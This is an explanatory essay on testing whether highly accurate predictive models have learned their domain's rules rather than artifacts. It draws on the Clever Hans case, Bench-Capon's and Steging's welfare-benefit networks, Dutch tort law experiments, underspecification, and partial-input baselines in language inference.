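# Checking whether an accurate predictive model has learned the rules of its domain

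## What does it mean for a model to have learned a domain rule?

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether a patient will fall ill. The entries in the description are its features, and the correct answer is the label. A learning algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit the training data, a collection of cases with known labels. The model's makers then measure how well it predicts the labels in the test data, a separate collection of cases not used in training.

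Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) give a typical example in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*. They built a model from the 2013 health records of 823,627 people in Maine who had no recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure. The features included age, sex, illnesses, prescriptions and hospital visits, and the label was whether the person received the diagnosis in 2014. They tested the model on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, with labels from 2015. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.870, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later received the diagnosis than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

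A good score on test data doesn't establish why a model's outputs match the labels. The model may have learned a domain rule, which is a condition or law in the subject itself that determines the correct answer, such as the age at which a benefit starts or the fact that like charges repel. Or it may rely on an artifact, which is a pattern in the data that predicts the label but isn't one of the domain's rules. Relying on an artifact is called using a shortcut.

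### Artifacts, shortcuts and leakage

A well-known example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse owned by the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, who in the early 1900s answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans's answers depended on the questioner, and reported the results in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. When asked to tap a number shown on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see it. Pfungst also used large blinders to block Hans's view of the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he could not.

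The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing once the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst then tested a case where the cue and the correct answer differed. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Under ordinary conditions, observers could have recorded about 90% success for years without discovering that Hans could not add. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* recounts that Sturm named machine-learning systems that appear to solve a problem but do not "horses", after Hans.

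*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparable cue in a public collection of chest X-rays. Of the test images that showed a collapsed lung, 80% also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A widely used type of network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 where there was a drain and 0.77 where there was none. The patients without a drain are untreated, and for them the condition can be fatal.

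According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Many definitions require that the cue stop working at some point. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the genuine features supply during training, but adds none once the model is in use. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reserves the word for rules that fail in the real world. These definitions suit an engineer who wants to prevent failures, but they are too narrow for asking whether a model has learned a rule, because a model can rely on a cue that never stops working without having learned the rule. Hans would have kept succeeding if every questioner had known the answer, even though he could not add.

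Leakage occurs when researchers create the artifact themselves by the way they collect, sample, process or split the data. The features or the test set then contain information about the answer that would not be there in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) uses the blood-pressure model as an example of leakage. The feature ranking in the original study's appendix shows that five of the model's top six features were drugs for high blood pressure. Someone who takes such a drug may well have the condition already, without a recorded diagnosis, so the model may have been identifying old, undocumented cases instead of forecasting new ones. It is unclear how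 much of the 0.870 came from this, because the drugs have other uses and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a figure without them but did not compute it. They did make this kind of comparison for a model predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Removing mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission, lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64. In their view, no statistical method can reveal leakage by itself, because one has to know the order in which things happen to a patient.

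### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is a relation between a model and the labels: the share of test cases in which the output equals the label.

An explanation, by contrast, describes the model. One common kind is a surrogate, a simple, readable model such as a decision tree or rule list, which researchers fit to the outputs of the model they want to understand. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same output as that model. Another kind is a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to an output; SHAP is a well-known method for computing one. An attribution's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is also hard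 to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use proxies that can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

The remaining relation is between the model and the domain. Do the model's outputs depend on the conditions that really fix the correct answer?

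Each relation can hold without the other two. Suppose a city gives free travel to everyone aged 65 or over and to nobody else. In its file of 1,000 applications, every applicant aged 65 or over happens to hold a seniors' library card, and no younger applicant does.

| What the model computes | Labels in the file | Feature that the attribution credits | Model matches labels? | Explanation matches model? | Model matches domain? |
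| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes if the applicant has the card | All correct | Age | Yes (100%) | No | No |
| Yes if the applicant lives in the north of the city | All correct | Home district | No (55%) | Yes | No |
| Yes if the applicant is 65 or over | Clerks entered 300 wrongly | Card | No (70%) | No | Yes |

A surrogate fitted to the library-card model's outputs could easily be "yes if 65 or over". That surrogate agrees with the model on all 1,000 applications, so its fidelity is 100%, even though the model doesn't use age. The two would disagree on a 70-year-old without a card, but the file does not contain one.

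Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better scores cannot close this gap. Researchers compute a model's reliability by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and the faithfulness of an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither calculation uses the structure of the phenomenon, so the two results cannot establish, even together, that the model works as the phenomenon does.

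One of their examples is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks' outputs highlighted, among other things, the markers that show left and right on the film. The maps were right about the markers, since swapping them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays shifted the outputs much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. But the maps did not distinguish a marker from a patch of diseased lung. A person had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from to recognise the marker as an artifact.

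Oh and Jin's argument concerns sciences in which nobody yet knows the structure of the phenomenon. They conclude that the missing premise has to come from outside the model and its explanation. For an age limit, that premise is printed in the regulations, and a tester can write test cases from it. The relation between model and domain can therefore be checked, but only by someone who knows the domain.

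### How much "learned the rule" can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that the model uses the right features. If this is true for free travel, changing an applicant's age alone will sometimes change the output, adding or removing the library card never will, and a faithful attribution will credit age. The claim doesn't cover the age limit itself, so a model with a cut-off of 60 would satisfy it while giving the wrong answer for everyone between 60 and 64.

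A stronger version of the claim is that the model answers correctly wherever the rule decides the outcome. Most real decisions involve several conditions. If the city also requires applicants to be residents, an application from a non-resident fails at any age, so it doesn't test the age limit. The deciding cases for a rule are those that meet every other condition, so that the rule alone settles the answer. For the age limit, these are the applications from residents. If the claim is true, the model should score nearly perfectly on a dedicated test set, made only of deciding cases, even when the artifact points to the wrong answer, as with the 70-year-old who has no card. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, built such sets for a fictional welfare benefit with six conditions.

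Such test cases can be difficult to build outside the law. Oh and Jin consider a diagnosis in which sick and healthy patients always lie differently on the X-ray table. A model that detects disease and a model that detects posture then give identical outputs on every image anyone can collect. Adding hospitals does not help. If patients at a new hospital break this pattern, the problem was the easier kind that ordinary testing catches, and if they don't, the two models still agree. An X-ray of a sick patient lying as the healthy ones do would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to produce it by editing an image or find a ward that takes every X-ray in the same position.

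In the strongest sense, a model has learned a rule if it computes that rule internally. For the age limit, one program might compare the applicant's age with the stored number 65, while another looks the age up in a table with an entry for each whole number from 0 to 100. The two programs give the same answer for every age in that range, so testing those ages can't distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by changing their internals, because replacing the stored 65 with 67 flips the answers for both 65 and 66, whereas changing one table entry flips the answer for only one age. They can also test an age outside the range, such as 101, for which the table has no entry. To claim that a model computes a rule is therefore to predict what will happen when researchers alter its parts or give it unfamiliar inputs.

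This version is somewhat imprecise, because whether a model "computes the rule" depends on the level of detail. Two models can both make the comparison with 65 but carry it out in entirely different ways. Oh and Jin make the same point about models with a known causal structure built into their architecture, which match that structure only down to the level of detail their designers specified.

Which version of the claim matters depends on how the model will be used. Someone who only wants to know who may travel free needs correct answers, and Oh and Jin accept that a good record is enough for prediction. A scientist who wants to infer a mechanism from the model needs the claim about its internals to be true.

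### What an average can hide

Even the claim about right answers goes well beyond what overall accuracy can support, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Let *e* be the model's error rate over all test cases. Let *p* be the share of those cases that fall in some region, such as the deciding cases for one rule. Write *r* for the error rate inside the region and *s* for the error rate outside it. Then

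*e* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

Since *s* cannot be negative, *p* × *r* is at most *e*, and so *r* is at most *e*/*p*. An error rate also cannot exceed 1. The highest error rate compatible with the average is therefore min(1, *e*/*p*), and the model reaches it when as many of its errors as possible fall inside the region. For a model that is 99% accurate (*e* = 0.01), tested on 10,000 cases:

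| Share of cases in the region (*p*) | Cases in the region | Errors available | Highest possible error rate in the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

A model with 99% overall accuracy must be right at least 95% of the time in a region that holds 20% of the cases. But it could get every case wrong in a region that holds 1% of them. It could also decide by coin toss in a region that holds 2% and still average 99%, if it made no errors elsewhere.

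Real models often do much better than this worst-case bound. The hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined missed 1.9% of 643 fractures overall and 10% of the 38 subtle ones, where the bound would have allowed about 32%. But a model that relies on a shortcut can easily reach the worst case. An artifact predicts well only if it rarely disagrees with the rule, and a model that relies on it alone makes all its errors where the two disagree. If 1% of applicants had a library card at the wrong age, the library-card model would be 99% accurate but wrong about all of them. Results by subgroup would reveal this, but according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard industry leaderboards rarely report them.

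The same arithmetic applies to a surrogate if we count its disagreements with the model instead of errors. At a fidelity of 0.99, a surrogate can differ from its model on every case in a region that holds 1% of the data. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race in four datasets, and found it up to 21% lower for disadvantaged groups than on average. If the deciding cases make up 1% of the data, a model can get all of them wrong while its surrogate gets all of them right, and fidelity is still 99% if the two agree everywhere else. Someone reading the surrogate would find the correct rule and wrongly conclude that the model follows it.

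## Can a highly accurate model have missed the rules?

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Such a network can score about 99% on ordinary test data while ignoring some of the conditions that determine the answer. Bench-Capon demonstrated this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), using an invented welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. He preferred an invented problem because he would know its rules exactly and could check whether a network had learned them.

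### A benefit with six conditions

An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The applicant is at least 60 if a woman, or at least 65 if a man (the age-gender rule).
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient (the patient-distance rule).

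Twelve features encode this information. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features to see whether irrelevant data would confuse the networks.

Bench-Capon's training set held 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. For each ineligible case, his program picked one condition for the applicant to fail, choosing each equally often, and filled in the remaining features at random. Most ineligible applicants therefore failed several conditions, about four on average. Steging and colleagues later named this type A data. Bench-Capon's networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of new type A cases, respectively.

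He then made up applicants who met every condition except possibly the age-gender rule, and varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1, meaning "eligible", even at very low ages, and sex made no difference. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it classed people as eligible at far too young an age and put the gap between men and women at 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. None of the networks responded to the combination of patient type and distance.

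### Why four conditions are enough for 98.95%

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting the errors of a program that checks conditions 2 to 5 but assumes that everyone meets the age-gender and patient-distance rules. Out of 2,400 type A cases, the program gets all 1,200 eligible cases right, as well as the 800 ineligible cases built to fail one of the four conditions it checks. The other 400 cases were built to fail one of the two rules it ignores. The program wrongly accepts one of these only if the random values happen to satisfy all four conditions it checks. If each condition has a one-in-two chance of being satisfied, this happens in 1/16 of the 400 cases, or 25. Those 25 errors in 2,400 cases give the 98.95% accuracy that Bench-Capon reported.

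The one-in-two chance is a simplification that understates the problem. With the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues list, a random applicant has at least four paid contributions with probability 6/32 and less than £3,000 in capital with probability of about 0.3. Only the spouse and absence conditions each hold with probability 1/2. The chance of passing all four is then about 1.4%, so the program wrongly accepts about six of the 400 cases and scores 99.8%. Learning the other two rules could therefore raise its accuracy on type A data by only about 0.2 percentage points.

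To test his explanation, Bench-Capon generated what Steging and colleagues call type B data, in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. The same three networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33% on it.

He also trained new networks on type B data. Those with one and two hidden layers reached about 98% on type B test cases, while the one with three never got much above 80%. The new networks had the right five-year gap between the sexes, but they accepted women from 45 and men from 50, which is 15 years too early. This error lowers even type B accuracy by only about two percentage points, because one type B case in twelve fails on age, and roughly a quarter of those are within 15 years of the correct age limit.

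### The repetition with more data

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with current software. They trained networks on 50,000 cases as well as 2,400, because the original networks might have seen too little data, and ran every combination 50 times. They also measured accuracy on dedicated test sets for the age-gender and patient-distance rules. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for networks with one hidden layer.

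| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender set | Patient-distance set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 type A cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Half of the cases in the patient-distance set are eligible, so a network that accepts everyone scores 50%. The 50.05% in the top row is about what a network would score by ignoring the rule. In the age-gender set, 57.5% of the cases are ineligible, so a program that refused everyone would have scored higher than the networks' 52.14%.

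The 72.39% score on type B data implies that these networks had missed more than two rules. A program that ignored two of the six conditions and applied the other four perfectly would score 83.3%. Eligible cases are generated in the same way in both types of data, and the networks' type A score shows that they made few errors on them. Nearly all the type B errors must therefore be ineligible applicants whom the networks accepted. The networks accepted more than half of the ineligible applicants in that test.

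Adding training data improved accuracy, but changing the kind of data improved it much more, probably because that added more cases in which a single rule caused the refusal. The feature ranges imply that a type A set of 2,400 cases contains, on average, only one or two applicants who fail the age-gender rule and nothing else, while a type A set of 50,000 contains about 29. Type B sets of the same sizes contain 200 and about 4,200. Accuracy on the age-gender set rises in the same order, from 52% to 60%, 86% and 98.5%, so training on 2,400 type B cases gave better results on this rule than training on 50,000 type A cases.

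Training on type B cases nearly eliminated the faults but slightly lowered accuracy on type A test data. Networks trained on type B cases scored 96.13% with the small training sets and 99.64% with the large ones, compared with 98.97% and 99.80% for networks trained on the same number of type A cases. With either set size, a developer who chose by type A accuracy alone would have picked the network that had learned the rules less well.

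Networks this small can represent both rules. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age-gender and patient-distance rules and no noise features. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 type A cases, then scored 99.68% on the age-gender set and 97.75% on the patient-distance set. The simplification removed the noise and the other four conditions together, so it doesn't show which of the two had hindered learning. But it did make it harder to score well without the patient-distance rule, because a program that ignored that rule in the simplified problem would be only about 90% accurate.

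Other learning methods missed other rules in the welfare data. Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023) list several earlier attempts in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*. The program HeRo, which learns logical rules directly from cases, produced an accurate set of rules that left out contributions. Contributions were also the hardest condition for a method in which an expert explains the cases that the program got wrong. After the expert had explained six of these cases, the method produced very accurate rules, with only the distance threshold slightly off.

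### How to build a dedicated test set

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method, which they compare to unit testing, the programmer's practice of testing each component of a program separately. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and continue only if it is high enough for the intended use.
2. With the help of someone who knows the domain, choose the rules to check and build a dedicated test set for each.
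3. Run the model on each set, and compare its outputs with the correct ones both as a percentage and case by case.

To build deciding cases for one rule, the tester chooses values for the other features that meet all the other conditions, then varies the rule's own features across their full range. For the age-gender rule, the tester might start with a patient's spouse who lives in the UK, has £1,200 in capital, has paid all five contributions, and lives 20 miles from a hospital where the patient is an in-patient. The tester then varies only age and sex. At 55 the correct answer is no for both sexes, at 60 it is yes for a woman and no for a man, and at 65 it is yes for both. A model that ignores sex gives both 60-year-olds the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong.

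Steging and colleagues did this on a larger scale. Their age-gender set has 40 combinations of age and sex, each repeated 1,000 times with different values for the other features. Plotting the average output against age shows what kind of mistake a network makes. A flat line means the network ignores age, a sharp step in the wrong place means it has learned the wrong limit, and a gentle slope means it has no clear limit. In the networks trained on 50,000 type B cases, the step came at 60 for women and 65 for men.

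Such a set can miss a wrong threshold if its values are too widely spaced. Because the ages are multiples of five, a network with a threshold of 56 for women would give the same answers as one with a threshold of 60. To tell them apart, the tester has to include the ages on either side of the correct threshold, 59 and 60 for women. The sets for the simplified benefit did include every whole-number age.

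A percentage is also hard to interpret without the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. A ranking of important features cannot replace the test, because Steging, Renooij and Verheij found in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, exposed some of these networks' faults but not others.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also applied the method to real rules, articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which say when someone must repair damage suffered by another person. The person's act must have caused the damage, be unlawful, and be imputable to them through fault, the law or common opinion. If the act breached a statutory duty, that duty must have been meant to prevent such damage. Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, 112 of which carry a duty to repair.

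Networks with one or two hidden layers got everything right after training on 5,000 cases, enough to cover the whole domain. Steging and colleagues point out that a lookup table would do just as well there. They also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. Mean accuracy on ordinary test data was still 98.2% to 99.0%, depending on the number of layers. On the dedicated sets it was 92.8% to 95.7% for unlawfulness and 91.2% to 94.4% for imputability. The imputability scores are worse than they look, because 112 of the 128 cases in that set carry a duty to repair, and a program that always answered "duty" would score 87.5%.

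Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability". They base this on a table in which the mean output is 0.875 for cases where the act is not imputable and the correct output is 0, which they read as an error rate of 87.5% on those cases. But this figure is inconsistent with the accuracies they report. The set has only 16 such cases, and getting 14 of them wrong would limit accuracy to 89.1%, which is below all three reported means. The table's figure for unlawfulness, 0.018, is also inconsistent. It amounts to one error in 56 cases and implies an accuracy of about 99.4%, but the reported mean for the same type of network is 92.96%. A single network would produce both figures by getting 14 of 16 and 1 of 56 cases wrong, so the table probably shows one run and not the average of 50 runs it is described as showing.

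The accuracies give a safer estimate. If all the errors on the imputability set were among the 16 non-imputable cases, the networks got between 45% and 70% of those cases wrong on average. That is still a serious fault in a model with 98% or 99% ordinary accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the networks ignored the rule than an error rate of 87.5% would be. Scarcity could again explain the errors, since a training set of 500 would contain only about four of the 16 cases.

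### Small and flawed data

The type B repair depended on plentiful data with no mistakes. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) examines what happens without such data. The domain is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had already written its rules as a hierarchy in which 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues, and the verdict is "violation" only if all five are true. Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases from this hierarchy. They also added a fourth step to the method, retraining the model on tailored data if it fails the dedicated tests. As in type B data, each non-violation in the tailored data fails on exactly one issue.

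The performance scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, scaled here so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Always choosing the more common answer can raise accuracy but not this coefficient. The table shows means over 100 runs, with 5,000 training cases and no errors in the data.

| Test set | After ordinary training | After tailored training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test | 99.49 | 99.90 |
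| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The faults were much milder than in the welfare networks and were concentrated in issues 3 and 5, which have the most complex definitions. Tailored training reduced the faults and also slightly improved the ordinary score, which it had not done in the welfare experiment.

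Steging and colleagues then varied the size of the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases. Tailored data gave better results at every size, and its advantage was largest in small sets, which are typical of legal research. To imitate inconsistent case law, they flipped a share of the facts at random while leaving the verdicts unchanged. Tailored data kept its advantage on the ordinary test with up to about 30% of facts flipped, and on the dedicated sets with up to about 40%. It also did better at every level of missing facts below 100%.

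These errors are random, however. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that flipping verdicts, or groups of related facts, might be more realistic. The experiment doesn't cover errors that distort many cases in the same direction, as an outdated precedent could.

Real cases are also harder to use because they arrive as text, and experts would have to extract the 32 facts by hand. Models that read the text directly are far less accurate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.76 on real Article 6 cases for LEGAL-BERT, a language model trained on legal documents. F1 combines the share of predicted violations that are correct with the share of actual violations found, and its maximum is 1. A tester who followed the method strictly might not take such a model past the first step.

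### Equally accurate models with different rules

If ordinary data contain almost no cases where knowing a rule would change the prediction, a model can get the same score whether or not it has learned the rule. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only incidental details such as the random seed that sets the initial connection strengths. The models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs such as blurred photographs to probe a particular weakness. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging and language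 processing, among other fields.

The welfare networks behaved similarly. Over 50 runs with 50,000 type A cases, the standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points for ordinary accuracy and 3.87 for accuracy on the age-gender set. Each run also used newly generated data, so the random seed alone doesn't explain the spread. But nobody could have predicted from a network's ordinary accuracy how well it had learned the age limit.

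A larger model does not solve the problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of news articles labelled true or fake, in which each publisher's articles are either all true or all fake. A model can therefore match the labels as well by recognising publishers' styles as by assessing what the articles claim. A pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, ranked the articles almost perfectly, but it had used its extra capacity to learn the style more precisely. When style stopped predicting the label, the transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of ranking quality) as a simple model based on word counts.

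*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports a similar but less discouraging result for transformers trained on chains of operations, with one pair of operations left out of training each time. Accuracy on the chains seen in training was 88–94% whichever pair was missing. In four cases that the paper examines closely, accuracy on the missing pair was 73.2%, 55.3%, 54.4% and 28.2%. The paper explains that some operations discard information, so the chains seen in training leave several possibilities open for the missing pair. Even 28.2% was well above the 7.2% from a standard method of interpolating between known examples, so the model had learned more than the seen chains alone, but not the exact rule.

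### Tests of newer models

The welfare and tort networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 37 hidden units, and their results are best read as showing that the failure can happen, without measuring how often it happens in modern systems. Later work with language models has used the same data. In the 2025 paper *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues had a language model write a description of each case and trained LEGAL-BERT to extract the features from the text. A separate program then learned explicit rules from those features. Their system matched leading classifiers on F1 and other standard measures, which are averages of the kind that hid the missing rules in 1993.

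Other recent tests give a language model the rule and ask it to apply it. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles in which a witness is believed unless someone credible calls them a liar. If Alice reports that the train is late and Bob calls Alice a liar, the answer is no. If a third witness calls Bob a liar, the answer is yes again, so in a simple chain it depends only on whether the number of witnesses is odd or even. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was right 54.38% of the time on chains of up to 25 witnesses, where always answering yes would score 52%. In a harder version with branching accusations, the correct answer was no in 91% of the puzzles, so a model could score 91% by always answering no. The seven models in the study are now two years old, and their scores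 can't be used to judge current models.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) compares 30 language models on questions about industrial maintenance, about 45 derived from each of 118 rules, and examines the results rule by rule. If a model were equally likely to answer every question correctly, chance alone would make its accuracy vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.222, about three times as much. On average, models answered at most 10% or at least 90% of the questions correctly for 18.8% of the rules. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on any particular rule. However, a low score on a rule doesn't prove that the model failed to learn it, since questions about some rules may just be harder to understand.

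*Which Differences Matter?* (2026) presents a test that makes it harder to score well while ignoring the rule. Each group of four questions combines two rules with two situations, chosen so that changing either the rule or the situation changes the correct answer. The patient-distance rule happens to have this structure. At 30 miles the answer is yes for an in-patient and no for an out-patient, and at 70 miles the answers are reversed. A model that ignores either patient type or distance gets two of the four cases right. The test gives credit for a group only when all four answers are correct. A model that gets three of the four right in every group would score 75% on single questions and zero on complete groups. A model that gets every question right in three quarters of the groups and every question wrong in the rest would score 75% on both. The paper gives examples of models with equal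 scores on single questions that respond differently when the rule or the situation changes.

### Objections to dedicated test sets

One objection to dedicated test sets is that they may contain cases unlike anything in the training data. Applicants who fail only the age-gender rule hardly occur in type A data, so a poor score on them might reflect an unusual combination of features, and the fault might never matter in practice. Whether the fault matters depends on who applies. Bench-Capon thought that real claimants would resemble type B data, because people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, although he did not consider the argument conclusive. Steging and colleagues call type A the more realistic of the two because so little of it is controlled. A program that ignored both rules would make errors in about 0.2% of type A cases and 17% of type B cases. But the objection doesn't show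 that the networks had learned the rule. An age limit applies to every applicant, including those who are otherwise eligible, so a model that applies it only to familiar combinations of features has learned something narrower.

The method also requires someone to know the rules in advance, which calls into question the need to train a network. Steging and colleagues concede that in their Article 6 experiment a program containing the experts' rules would have outperformed the networks. The artificial domains are still useful for finding out how training goes wrong, and those findings can inform work where no complete set of rules exists. Partial knowledge can also be enough. Suppose a tester knows the age limit but not the other conditions, all of which must hold for approval. Every correctly approved application already meets the unknown conditions, so lowering only the applicant's age to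 below the limit produces a case that the age limit alone decides. This works only if the change doesn't affect another condition. In tort law it may well do so, because a breach of statutory duty figures in two conditions.

A harder objection to answer is that the method tests only the rules someone has listed. If a tester believed that the welfare benefit had just four conditions, with no age-gender or patient-distance rule, a network that had learned only those four would pass every dedicated test, and the tester would declare it sound. Bench-Capon made the same point about inspecting a network, arguing that without prior knowledge of the domain, nobody could tell that the four conditions it had found were incomplete. Dedicated sets can also miss an artifact that nobody suspects. If the tester copies a misleading feature into the test cases so that it still agrees with the correct answer,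 a model that relies on it will pass.

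## How are artifacts found in the data and the model?

Unlike dedicated test sets, some checks test for the artifact itself, and researchers can run them without knowing the rule. Many are control experiments, in which researchers remove something the prediction should depend on, retrain the model, and see whether its score stays as high. Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser recommended such controls in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018) because learning algorithms readily exploit flaws in experimental data.

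### Removing the information the rule needs

A partial-input baseline is a model trained from scratch on only part of each input. If the correct answer depends on the missing part, the model should do no better than always giving the most common answer.

The best-known examples come from language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, where always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most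 common label.

The artifact came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. They often used "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction, and replaced specific words with general ones to write an entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example of an entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to entailment.

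A high partial-input score shows that a model could do well on the data without the rule, but not that a model trained on the full input does so. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the hard pairs, so the full models were clearly using something more.

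Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ignores the premise. They chose examples that a simpler model had got right, probably through artifacts, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field, but follows once the premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer. On the 300 edited SNLI pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 76% to 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. They describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, which overlooks this exception, though the average was 73%. They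 treat a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise.

Researchers still use hypothesis-only models, partly to improve training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that such a model answers confidently. Removing this adjustment changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, so accuracy on ordinary test data barely showed whether training had given the artifact full weight.

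### Scrambling the labels or the features

In label scrambling, researchers randomly shuffle the labels among the cases, train again and measure the score. Since the features now carry no information about the labels, the score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the evaluation is faulty. For example, someone may have chosen the features that best matched the labels in the whole dataset before setting the test cases aside. To catch this mistake, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, as *Machine learning-driven multifunctional peptide engineering for sustained ocular drug delivery* did by keeping the same cross-validation and model selection.

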